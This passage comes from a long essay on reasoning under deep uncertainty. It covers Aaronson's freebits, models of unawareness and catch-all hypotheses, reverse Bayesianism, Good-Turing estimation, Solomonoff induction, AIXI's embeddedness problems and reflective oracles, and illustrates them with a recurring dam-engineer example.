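Aaronson's main proposal concerns an observer who does know where she is. If she knows a system's quantum state, she can calculate the probability of any measurement result. But she may have no probabilities for which state the system is in. Physics has laws for how states change, but no established law that fixes the universe's initial state or gives probabilities for the possible initial states. In his 2013 essay, Aaronson asks whether some of this ignorance could last until today and affect events people care about.

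In classical physics, a good enough instrument could measure a system's unknown state without disturbing it. The no-cloning theorem rules this out for a single quantum system. Aaronson uses the word "freebit" for a qubit (a two-state quantum system such as a spin) whose fullest possible physical description still involves Knightian uncertainty. A freebit has to be quantum because a predictor could read an ordinary bit without disturbing it.

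A qubit is a freebit only if no measurement anywhere in the universe, on the qubit itself or anything else, would reveal its density matrix. Aaronson illustrates this with a beam of light whose polarisation slowly drifts for no apparent reason. If the light turns out to come from a laser in the next room, a predictor can measure the laser and calculate the drift. Aaronson calls the laser a "past macroscopic determinant", a large-scale fact that somebody could have measured harmlessly in advance. The predictor wouldn't need to know whether a freebit had once affected how the laser was built. A freebit's history must therefore run back to the early universe without passing through any such determinant.

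Aaronson suggests the cosmic microwave background as a possible carrier of freebits. This radiation fills the universe, and much of it has travelled undisturbed since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. But he notes that something would have had to carry the freebits intact through those first 380,000 years, and that a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would presumably become predictable.

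A freebit matters only if it also has large effects. For example, an electron in someone's brain might absorb a photon, shifting a few molecules near a channel that lets sodium into a nerve cell. The channel might open and make the cell fire, which could set off other cells and eventually change a decision.

Aaronson represents what is known about a freebit by a set of density matrices. Suppose the most anyone could ever learn about a spin is that its vertical component lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The chance of "up" is then between 40 and 70 per cent. If the owner of the engineer's dam will reinforce it if and only if the result is "up", and the chance of failure is 0.02 with reinforcement and 0.2 without, the overall chance of failure is between 7.4 and 12.8 per cent. So the engineer may still be able to put bounds on a risk that depends on a freebit.

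He requires these sets to have no gaps. If a spin might have come from a process that gives "up" 40 per cent of the time or from one that gives it 70 per cent of the time, something could have chosen between the two processes at random with unknown odds, so every probability between 40 and 70 per cent is also possible.

### A test of predictability

Aaronson also defines what it would mean for a person, or any other physical system, to be unpredictable in this way. His definition assumes a predictor that knows what kind of system the subject is and receives a copy of what she sees and hears. The predictor may interview her or scan her brain, but it may not, for example, make her predictable by killing her. After watching and questioning her for a time *t*, it must give a rule for calculating the probabilities of her future behaviour from what she sees and hears from then on.

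The test compares the predictor's probabilities with those of a godlike intelligence that knows the exact physical state of the subject and her surroundings. The difference is half the sum of the gaps across all possible behaviours. For example, if the only question is whether she will order tea, and the predictor gives a 30 per cent chance when the right figure is 32 per cent, the difference is 0.02. A predictor succeeds if, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* over any random events in her surroundings, the difference is below some margin *ε*. Aaronson calls a class of systems "mechanistic" if, however small *ε* and *δ* are, some predictor succeeds after some finite time, and "free" otherwise.

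Radioactive atoms are mechanistic by this definition, because repeated experiments can reveal their decay rates to any desired precision. A computer with a quantum random-number generator is also mechanistic. Aaronson admits that the definition sets no limit on *t*, so people would count as mechanistic even if a predictor had to watch them for 10<sup>100</sup> years.

The definition also assumes that the right probabilities exist, since the godlike intelligence knows them. A system is free if nobody inside the world can learn its probabilities. The uncertainty would then be Knightian only in the sense that informed people might never agree on the probabilities.

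### Objections and replies

Someone who knows nothing about a qubit could treat every direction of its arrow as equally likely. The average arrow then has zero length, and each result has a chance of one half whichever way she measures. In 2013 a reader of Aaronson's blog asked how anyone could tell a freebit from a qubit that is merely random. If one photon of each kind arrived from deep space, each measurement would give an ordinary result, and no run of results could prove that the freebit had no probability. On Aaronson's definition the photons differ in their histories, so only someone who could trace those histories could tell them apart.

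Aaronson generally answers people who want a probability for everything by saying that Bayes' rule is a way to revise a prior, not to choose one. He has separate answers for those who propose a universal prior and those who say that betting behaviour reveals a probability. The uniform prior would give the engineer a number, but if the owner's decisions depended on freebits, he might reinforce nine dams out of ten while she kept predicting five, and she could not have foreseen this from the physics. She could learn from his record, though the next freebit need not resemble the last.

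The physicist Victor Stenger defended a uniform prior by arguing that the early universe was so hot that its state must have been essentially random. Aaronson replies that a completely random state would have had the highest possible entropy, or disorder, but entropy has risen since then, so it must have started low. Like some other physicists, he suspects that the early order lay in gravity, which nobody yet knows how to describe at those temperatures. He also notes that Stephen Hawking once calculated that radiation from black holes carries no information about what fell in, but that most experts now think it does. These points weaken Stenger's argument but provide no evidence for freebits.

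Aaronson doubts that unknown quantum states make the weather free, even if they can tip decisions. A computer with the best measurements that quantum mechanics allows might calculate a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly could change whether the storm happens but would hardly change the 23 per cent, which is already an average over a vast number of possible histories. A brain may be different, because a single nerve cell close to its firing threshold could change the probability of a decision, and one bad decision can change the rest of a person's life.

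His reply about the weather depends on the other details being random in the ordinary way. If the air were full of freebits, there would be no agreed probabilities to average over, although the freebits' effects might still cancel out. He concedes that nobody knows the answer for the brain. When the philosopher Mark Balaguer asked neuroscientists whether the apparent randomness of nerve cells comes from quantum events, they said either that the answer was unknown or that it was a question for physicists. Albrecht and Phillips's calculation suggests that amplification is easy, which could count for or against a role for freebits. If the noise in nerve cells comes from countless collisions in warm water, it probably has well-behaved statistics, and a lone freebit would be lost in it.

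Aaronson regards a thought experiment about a gerbil as the most serious objection to his picture specifically. A computer runs a deterministic program that converses like a person, and it breaks ties between equally good options by using the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil's movements are Knightian, his picture counts the whole system as free. Without the gerbil, the program behaves just as intelligently but is no longer free, which makes freedom look trivial. He answers that somebody could replace the gerbil with another source of noise without changing the program, whereas a brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking. The objection is stronger against freebits as an account of free will than as an account of unpredictability, because a forecaster would have just as much trouble predicting the computer if the noise came from inside the machine.

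A reader of the blog raised another difficulty: the hot gas that released the microwave background is well understood, so it should count as a past macroscopic determinant, just like the laser. Aaronson replied that he distrusts the step from "hot and well mixed" to "fully understood", again because of Hawking's radiation, but that if closer study of the gas confirmed the objection, the microwave background would be ruled out as a carrier. He agreed with the reader that more exotic particles were unpromising, because any that passed through the gas unaffected would hardly interact with a brain either.

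Another reader, writing as Shmi Nux, objected to one part of the essay in a mostly favourable summary called *Quotes and Notes*. Aaronson suggests that where a quantum state has evolved undisturbed since the early universe, a present decision might count as the cause of that state. Shmi Nux found the language of backward causation misleading, since one could say instead that people discover something about the past. The objection doesn't weaken the case for Knightian uncertainty, which doesn't need backward causation.

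Aaronson says he is sceptical of the freebit picture, and he claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. It would fail if predictors could forecast people as reliably as astronomers forecast comets, if physicists found a simple description of the universe's initial state, or if every quantum state that affects a decision turned out to have a past macroscopic determinant. He thinks a delay of ten seconds between a quantum event and the decision it affects would be acceptable, but a delay of a year would not.

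## Possibilities the agent has not thought of

An observer may know little about a spin, but she knows that a measurement will find it pointing one way or the other. An engineer who approved a dam in 1930 could not be sure she had thought of every way it could fail. No state in her model included software faults, a real possibility she was unaware of.

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. An engineer who puts the chance of a meteorite strike at one in a billion has thought of meteorites, and so has one who can't put any number on it. Even an engineer who puts the chance at zero has considered the possibility and ruled it out. All of them, if asked about meteorites, can report a view they already held. But asking an engineer in 1930 about software would have required explaining it, which would have ended the engineer's unawareness.

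It isn't always clear whether an agent has thought of a possibility. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, doctors stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants off, and the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that the bowls could help spread the disease. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010), an economic theory of how people should change their beliefs when they discover new possibilities, treats such a link as a possibility that is already listed but has a probability of zero. That is a better description of a doctor who had dismissed the link than of one who had never thought of it.

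### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent an event as a set of states, and say that an agent knows an event if it occurs in every state she considers possible. Some of them hoped to represent unawareness by letting the agent overlook what her evidence implies. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, illustrate the problem with Sherlock Holmes. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at a dog. The night was silent, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still considers all three states possible: a human came, a dog came, or nobody did.

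Watson seems to be unaware of the human intruder, since he doesn't know that there was one and doesn't know that he doesn't know. But in this model he is unaware of the human intruder only on silent nights, which are exactly the nights when nobody came. "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" and "nobody came" are therefore true in the same states, so in the model they are the same event. By the model's definition Watson is aware of that event, so he would be aware of the possibility he was overlooking.

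Dekel and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They set three conditions on unawareness:

- An agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the engineer is unaware of software faults. By the third condition, she is unaware of her unawareness of them. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know about this unawareness. But the second condition makes "she does not know that she is unaware of software faults" true in every state. So she doesn't know something that is true in every state. In standard models, agents know whatever is true in every state, so these models can't include an agent who is unaware of anything.

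Dropping that assumption doesn't help much. It seems reasonable to require that an agent who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as that the spillway is blocked if it is blocked. Even with only this weaker requirement, an agent who is unaware of even one claim is unaware of every claim and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two premises of standard models. First, every state completely describes a way the world might be, so each claim is either true or false in it. Second, whether an agent knows a claim depends only on the set of states where the claim is true. "The spillway is either blocked or clear" and "I do not know that I am unaware of software faults" are both true in every state, so a standard model must treat them as the same claim. It therefore can't represent an engineer who knows the first and has never thought of the second.

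They would rather give up the first premise and allow the states in the engineer's mind to differ from those on the modeller's list. In her states, a claim about software would be neither true nor false. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) presents a model for several agents that satisfies the proposed conditions. The model has many state spaces instead of one, some with a richer vocabulary than others.

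*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) disputes that the 1998 theorem establishes its famous conclusion. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models may fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two. Even if the theorem is as important as people usually think, it is about how knowledge is represented and doesn't show that an unaware agent can't have probabilities. The theorem is also consistent with the engineer knowing that she has overlooked something, as long as she doesn't know what.

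### Giving a probability to "something else"

An engineer who suspects her list of possibilities is incomplete can add an entry for everything she has left out. Philosophers call this entry a catch-all hypothesis, a term Abner Shimony introduced in 1970. She would not need one if her prior covered every possible world, but few people would claim to have such a prior.

Statisticians had argued about the idea earlier, in a discussion that Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reproduces. George Barnard, a British statistician, doubted that anyone could list every hypothesis that might explain the data. The American statistician L. J. Savage replied that a "something else" hypothesis would complete the list, and that this would work if one could honestly consider that hypothesis rather improbable. It is hard to know what to do with such a hypothesis when evidence arrives.

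Suppose an engineer finds water seeping from a dam. Her credence is 0.6 that the foundation has cracked, 0.3 that a drain is blocked, and 0.1 that the cause is something else. She then discovers that the water is surprisingly warm. She gives this a 5 per cent chance if the foundation has cracked and 1 per cent if a drain is blocked. To apply Bayes' rule, she also needs the chance of warm water if the cause is something else. The result depends heavily on the figure she chooses.

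| Chance of warm water if "something else" | Cracked foundation | Blocked drain | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | 23% | 2% | 75% |

The right figure would be an average over all the causes she hasn't thought of, weighted by how likely each one is. She can't calculate it because she can't list those causes. She can still compare the causes on her list, because in every row a crack is ten times as likely as a blocked drain. But she can't tell from the evidence alone whether to look for a third cause.

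Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, thought the comparison was enough. In an exchange with Barnard that Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017) also records, he gave other hypotheses a small probability, ε, and reasoned as though one of the listed hypotheses were true. Barnard objected, reasonably, that the resulting probability could not then be compared with one from another experiment. The engineer's 91 per cent depends on her list being complete, and a colleague's 91 per cent for another dam depends on a different list being complete. If one list is much less complete than the other, the two figures shouldn't be trusted equally.

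A catch-all can also supply probability for new theories. Each new theory takes a share of the catch-all's probability, and the older theories keep what they had. John Earman, a philosopher of science, noticed that this treats later theories unfairly. If the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 but the fifth gets only about 0.006, even though nothing about the fifth theory justifies the lower probability.

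Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, represent the catch-all with a set of probability functions instead of choosing a single figure for what it predicts. When someone formulates a new theory, they split it off from the catch-all. This approach reflects what the agent doesn't know more accurately, but it does not preserve the usual Bayesian guarantee that an agent with enough evidence will converge on the true hypothesis.

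In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense to the person using it, because "none of the above" is clear only against some complete set of possibilities, which that person lacks. They concede that this argument may rule out too much, since people have credences about many things they can't describe precisely. They therefore accept that an agent may use a catch-all, but are not convinced that rationality requires one.

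History suggests that the catch-all deserves more than a token probability, at least for fundamental science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they could think of when the evidence supported another equally well. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who thought that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the same parts in its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If such oversights were common in the past, scientists are probably making similar ones now.

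The argument applies to today's scientists only to the extent that they, like Darwin, fail to think of alternatives to their theories. There are far more scientists now, and they may search more thoroughly. An unconceived theory matters to a risk assessment only if it would change the forecast. Nobody in 1850 had thought of relativity, but relativity predicts practically the same loads on a dam as Newton's mechanics. The historical record Stanford cites is a better reason to doubt that a theory is the final truth than to doubt its predictions in familiar conditions.

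### Making room for a new possibility

When an agent thinks of a new possibility, she has to give it some probability and take that probability from the others. Bayes' rule can't tell her how, because it only redistributes credence among states already on the list. Karni and Vierø propose that she keep the old odds between those states. Suppose the engineer has a credence of 0.6 that a dam would survive a great flood intact and 0.4 that the wall would collapse. She then realises that the wall might hold while the river cuts a new channel round it. If she gives this outcome 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in the same proportion as before, so 0.6 becomes 0.48 and 0.4 becomes 0.32.

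They call the rule "reverse Bayesianism". If the engineer later ruled out the new channel, Bayes' rule would return her to 0.6 and 0.4.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from people's choices. Suppose the engineer can bet on the wall surviving intact, which pays 100 dollars, or on its collapse, which pays 140. At first the bets are worth 60 and 56 dollars to her, so she prefers the first. Neither bet pays anything if the river goes round the wall, so thinking of that outcome gives her no obvious reason to change her preference. With the new credences the bets are worth 48 and 44.80 dollars, so she still prefers the first. Karni and Vierø assume that all such preferences stay the same, as do people's attitudes to known odds, and these assumptions imply the constant ratio.

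The rule also covers new options. In their model, a state specifies the outcome of each available act. Two acts, such as reinforcing a dam or leaving it alone, and two possible outcomes give 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 states. Adding a third outcome gives 3<sup>2</sup> = 9 states, and the rule preserves the odds between the four old ones. Adding a third act instead, such as lowering the reservoir, gives 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 states, because each old state splits into two according to the new act's outcome. The rule then preserves the odds between these pairs.

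The rule doesn't determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption that narrows the choice. Without some assumption of this kind, two engineers who agree on everything beforehand can both follow the rule and still disagree about how dangerous the dam is.

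Steele and Stefánsson make a more basic objection, that a discovery may rightly change the old odds. In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had never crossed your mind. You should now think an affair less likely, relative to their being just good friends, than you did before.

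The same can happen at a dam. Suppose the engineer's odds on a cracked foundation were 1 to 4 before she saw any seepage, and she thinks seepage is six times as likely with a crack as without one. When she sees some, her odds rise to 6 to 4, a credence of 0.6 in a crack. A colleague then mentions that a buried water pipe could be leaking at the same spot, whether or not the foundation is cracked. She now judges seepage to be only twice as likely with a crack as without one, so her odds fall to 2 to 4 and her credence in a crack to one third. Keeping the old ratio of 6 to 4 would have been a mistake, because it rested on seepage that the pipe may explain.

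A defender could say that the old credences were really about a crack without a leaking pipe, and that those odds haven't changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider a reply like this and find it ad hoc. The engineer is still asking what she asked before, which is whether the foundation has cracked.

In another of their examples, the new idea is only a finer distinction. You expect a cinema to show a foreign-language film, either a thriller or a comedy, then realise that the dialogue may be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would choose easy dialogue, which you associate with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely. You could instead add the distinction without changing the odds of a thriller against a comedy, then revise those odds in a second step. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because you have observed nothing new that could justify the second step.

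Roussos (2024) divides the process differently in *Awareness revision and belief extension*. Responding to similar counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani, he asks first how the agent's list of possibilities changes, and then how her credences should extend to the new list. This order seems right, because the engineer can't tell which odds to keep until she has worked out how the pipe bears on what she already believed. Karni and Vierø's rule is still a sensible default when the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones, and Steele and Stefánsson accept it in such cases. But the agent has to judge for herself whether that condition holds.

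### Estimating how often surprises happen

An agent can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise without knowing what the surprise will be. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin, whom Steele and Stefánsson discuss, base the probability of the catch-all on how often the agent has overlooked things before. When events in a sequence fall into kinds, statisticians have a precise method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. Alan Turing devised it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

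Suppose a dam authority has recorded 200 incidents and sorted them by cause. Fourteen of the causes appear only once. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next incident will have a new cause as 14/200, or 0.07.

To see why, suppose someone removes a random incident from the record and treats it as the next to happen. It would be a surprise if none of the other 199 were of the same kind, which is true of the fourteen and no others. So the chance of a surprise is 14 in 200.

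The algebra shows that the rule doesn't require a list of possible kinds. If an incident has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being of kind *i*, the expected number of kinds that appear exactly once among *N* incidents is the sum of *Np<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> over all kinds. Dividing by *N* leaves the sum of

*p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>,

which is the chance that the last incident is of a kind that the first *N* − 1 did not include. Kinds that nobody has imagined are part of this sum, although the analyst only has to count the ones that occurred once.

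The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, that the probabilities of the different kinds stay the same, and that the authority records every kind equally reliably. If dams switch from manual to computer-controlled gates, the probabilities change, and the old record will understate the chance of a new kind of incident. Even if all three assumptions hold, the count could easily have been 10 or 18 by chance instead of 14, which would have made the estimate 0.05 or 0.09.

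The estimate is also useful only if the authority's categories separate incidents that call for different precautions. If the authority described every incident in full detail, no two would match, and the rule would give a probability of 1 that the next incident is new. If it used only "mechanical" and "other", the rule would give a probability of zero. The engineer had a similar problem in deciding which dams were comparable to hers.

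The rule also doesn't indicate how severe a new incident would be. The 0.07 is only the chance that the next incident is new, and a new incident could be a jammed valve or the loss of the whole dam. Risk analysts who worry about accident scenarios missing from their lists usually care most about the rare, severe ones, which a record of 200 mostly minor incidents is least likely to contain. Still, the rule shows that an agent with an incomplete list, like the authority, can sometimes have a well-supported probability that something new will happen, even with no idea what it will be.

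### A learning agent that meets unlisted states

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, studied how a computer program could handle states missing from its list once it reaches them. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each state it knows. In their model, an action can take the program to a state for which it has no estimates. The program then adds the state to its list, uses the average value of the known states as a first estimate, and corrects that estimate through experience.

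The program learns over *T* episodes of *H* steps each, and returns to the same starting state after every episode. Zhu and colleagues measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with an ideal agent that knows every state and always acts optimally. If there are *S* states and *A* actions, they prove that, with high probability, the regret is at most of the order of

√(*H*<sup>3</sup>*SAT*) + *H*<sup>4</sup>*SA* + *H*<sup>2</sup>*S*√*T*,

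leaving aside logarithmic factors. For long runs, the bound grows with the square root of *T*. Four times as many episodes roughly double the total regret, so the average regret per episode halves. The program therefore does almost as well as the ideal agent in the long run.

The last term is added because the program starts with an incomplete list. Zhu and colleagues say that their bound matches the best results for programs that know every state from the start, provided there are at least *H* × *S* actions. With 200 states and episodes of ten steps, that means 2,000 actions. With only five actions, the last term is 20 times as large as the first. Eventual success is still guaranteed, but learning could take much longer.

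It also depends on strong assumptions: the number of states is finite, the program knows all its possible actions from the start, and unlisted states are very probably no better than the average known one. Zhu and colleagues call the last assumption the "homeland condition". It keeps the program's initial estimates high enough for its learning method to work, but it doesn't limit how bad an unlisted state can be.

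Every state must also have some minimum chance of coming next, whatever the current state and action. For 10,000 episodes of ten steps, and a guarantee that may fail 3 per cent of the time, the minimum is about 0.46 per cent at every step. The program then has a 99 per cent chance of reaching any given state within the first 100 episodes. A state with a one in a million chance would violate the assumption, and many of the disasters risk analysts worry about are at least that rare. The program can also learn from a terrible state by visiting it, because it starts afresh in the next episode, but people living below a dam may not survive its first failure.

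## A prior over every computable world

Zhu and colleagues' program starts with an incomplete list of states and adds to it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor whose list would contain, from the start, every pattern a computer can generate. This predictor would never need a catch-all, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world being predicted.

The predictor receives a sequence of 0s and 1s, which could encode anything, such as the readings from a dam's gauges. It gives a probability for each digit before the digit arrives. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print such sequences, including programs that use coin tosses to choose some digits. A program that is *L* bits long gets a prior weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. No program may be the beginning of another, so the weights can't add up to more than 1. For example,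 the programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Adding the program 1 would bring the total to 1.5, but the rule excludes it because 10, 110 and 111 begin with 1.

From then on the predictor uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a program that prints 0 for ever is 10 bits long, and one that tosses a fair coin for every digit is 5 bits long. The coin-tossing program starts out 32 times as probable as the other. Each 0 that arrives doubles the odds in favour of the program that prints only 0s, so the two are equally probable after five 0s, and after fifteen the program that prints only 0s is 1,024 times as probable.

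### The bound on its errors

Suppose that a program of *L* bits prints the sequence that actually occurs, and let *p<sub>t</sub>* be the probability that the predictor gave to the digit in place *t*. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the prior probability of the whole sequence so far. This cannot be less than the weight of the program that prints it, so

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>n</sub>* ≥ 2<sup>−*L*</sup>.

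Taking logarithms to base 2 and changing the signs turns this into

−log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>1</sub> − log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>2</sub> − … − log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>n</sub>* ≤ *L*.

The left-hand side is the predictor's log loss. It grows by at least 1 whenever the predictor gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most *L* times, however long the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also covers smaller errors. If *p* is the probability given to the correct digit, the error 1 − *p* is never more than −ln *p*, so the errors add up to at most *L* ln 2, or about 0.69*L*. For a 1,000-bit program, the errors total at most 693 over an infinite sequence, so they must shrink towards zero.

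If the program tosses coins, nobody can predict every digit, but the predictor's probabilities approach the program's own. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a similar bound on the expected sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* compares the predictor with someone who knows the program. If that person's mistakes increase 10,000-fold, the predictor's extra mistakes increase only about a hundredfold.

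Aaronson suggests that an "algorithmic Bayesian" might conclude from this that the predictor either learns to predict a system or fails only to the extent that the system is random. That would leave no room for Knightian uncertainty, or for the freebits Aaronson proposes.

### Aaronson's reply

One answer is to build a sequence that defeats the predictor. Each digit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a higher probability than 0, and 1 otherwise, so the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. Every digit is fixed, but no program can print the sequence, because the predictor can fail in this way at most *L* times on the output of an *L*-bit program. Aaronson's other example is the binary digits of Chaitin's constant, which is roughly the chance that a randomly generated program will eventually stop. The predictor does hardly better than chance on these digits too.

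An algorithmic Bayesian has a good defence against such sequences. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that the mixture can be judged against rival predictors without assuming anything about how the world works. Whatever sequence occurs, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of any computable rival by at most a constant, equal to the length of the rival's program. So the sequence that defeats Solomonoff's predictor also defeats every computable predictor. Aaronson doesn't rely on such sequences anyway, because he is very reluctant to suppose that physics can generate them.

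His main objection is that the guarantee applies only in the long run, and that the predictor can never know it has found the right program. A program that prints a trillion 0s and then switches to 1s can be only a few dozen bits longer than one that prints 0s forever, because a trillion takes 40 binary digits to write. No matter how many 0s have arrived, some program on the list predicts that the next digit will be a 1.

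A person's brain might take an enormous program to describe. Aaronson supposes that 10<sup>14</sup> bits would be enough, about one for each connection between nerve cells, though he suspects this is too low. Spread over a life of 80 years, that allows about 40,000 bits of surprise a second. Someone who made one yes-or-no decision every second for 80 years would make only about 2.5 billion decisions, so a predictor could get all of them wrong without exceeding the bound.

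This shows that the guarantee is useless over a human lifetime, but not that people are so hard to predict, because the bound is only an upper limit on the predictor's errors. If a program of a million bits captured a person's habits well enough to be right nine times in ten, Solomonoff's predictor would soon do almost as well, even though it would take far longer to learn the rest of the brain. It would also have a precise credence about every decision. But nothing would guarantee that its credences were close to the right ones, so another well-informed predictor could reasonably disagree. An engineer predicting a single dam failure has even less assurance, because the bound doesn't limit when the errors occur or how much harm each one does.

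### Which programming language?

The length of a program depends on the language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* acknowledges that for any sequence of digits, however complicated, some language has a one-bit program for it. But a program in one language can run in another with the help of an interpreter, and this limits how much the weights under the two languages can differ. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, the weights differ by a factor of at most 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

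A constant factor makes no difference given an infinite sequence of data, but a factor of 10<sup>30</sup> matters a great deal to someone with limited data. The engineer and her colleague reached opposite recommendations because their starting probabilities, 1 in 100 and 1 in 400, differed by a factor of four, which a two-bit difference in program length would produce.

The usual remedy is to allow only "natural" languages, those with no built-in bias towards particular complicated sequences. One proposed test is whether a language has a short interpreter in some agreed reference language. But there is no agreed reference language, and the *Treatise* concedes that looking for the most natural one is circular. More data doesn't always remove the disagreement either. Sterkenburg notes that for any two predictors of Solomonoff's type, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.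 *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) adds to the variety by describing predictors that have the same guarantee but are not Solomonoff priors in any language. This approach therefore does not provide a prior that every rational person must share.

### A predictor outside its own list

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that explains why no computer could run Solomonoff's predictor. Suppose a program could learn to predict every computable sequence. A second program could run the first, check which digit it gives the higher probability, and print the other. The second program's output is computable, and the first never learns to predict it. So a predictor that covers every computable sequence cannot be computable.

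Solomonoff's predictor covers every computable world and is therefore uncomputable. This creates a problem if the predictor is part of the world it is predicting. Its list contains only worlds that programs can generate, and a world in which its own forecasts affect events need not be one of them, in which case the list omits the true hypothesis. A real computer could run an approximation, which would fit inside a computable world, but by Putnam's argument the approximation would fail on some computable sequence.

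The problem is clearest for an agent that acts as well as predicts. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which at each step takes an action *a* and receives a percept *e*, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Each hypothesis ν is a program that gives the probability of any series of percepts in response to any series of actions. AIXI averages the hypotheses using weights that favour short programs:

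ξ(*e*<sub>1</sub>…*e<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>t</sub>*) = sum over ν of *w*<sub>ν</sub> × ν(*e*<sub>1</sub>…*e<sub>t</sub>* ‖ *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>t</sub>*).

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected total reward, allowing for what it will learn along the way.

The actions appear only to the right of the double bar, as inputs. No hypothesis predicts what AIXI will do, and none allows an event in the world to change how it chooses. AIXI is therefore like Alexei, Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player. If it controlled the dam's gates, it could predict how the river would respond to each setting, but it could not consider that a flood might damage its circuits and make it choose badly.

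### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious fix is to write the actions and percepts as a single sequence, *a*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub>…, and use Solomonoff's prior to predict all of it. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent "joint AIXI" and test it in a very simple world, where each percept is a copy of the previous action.

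For some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the percepts so far provably falls towards zero, even though the percepts are easy to predict. With the same actions, AIXI's probability stays above a fixed positive number, because the copying world is one of the worlds it considers. Joint AIXI also treats its own actions as evidence about the world, so a program gains weight if it predicts those actions well, even if it predicts the percepts badly.

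The failure may never occur in practice. The proof needs an adversary to choose a series of actions that no program could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. They also found a partial fix. Some programs on Solomonoff's list print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales them to add up to 1 at every step, it learns any deterministic world that a program can generate, whatever its actions, as long as the percepts keep coming. It is an open question whether it can also learn worlds that involve chance.

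### Reflective oracles

The other approach is to enlarge the list until it includes the agent. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A halting oracle, for example, can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. But it can't in general predict programs that themselves consult a halting oracle, so an agent that used one would again be outside its own list.

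*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program will print 1 with a probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

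Randomness helps when a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and the rules allow a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle can meet these conditions for every program at once.

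A reflective oracle also lets agents reason about one another. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were deterministic and could predict each other perfectly, each would have to outguess the other. With a reflective oracle, both choose heads half the time. In general, agents that use the oracle to maximise their expected reward play a Nash equilibrium.

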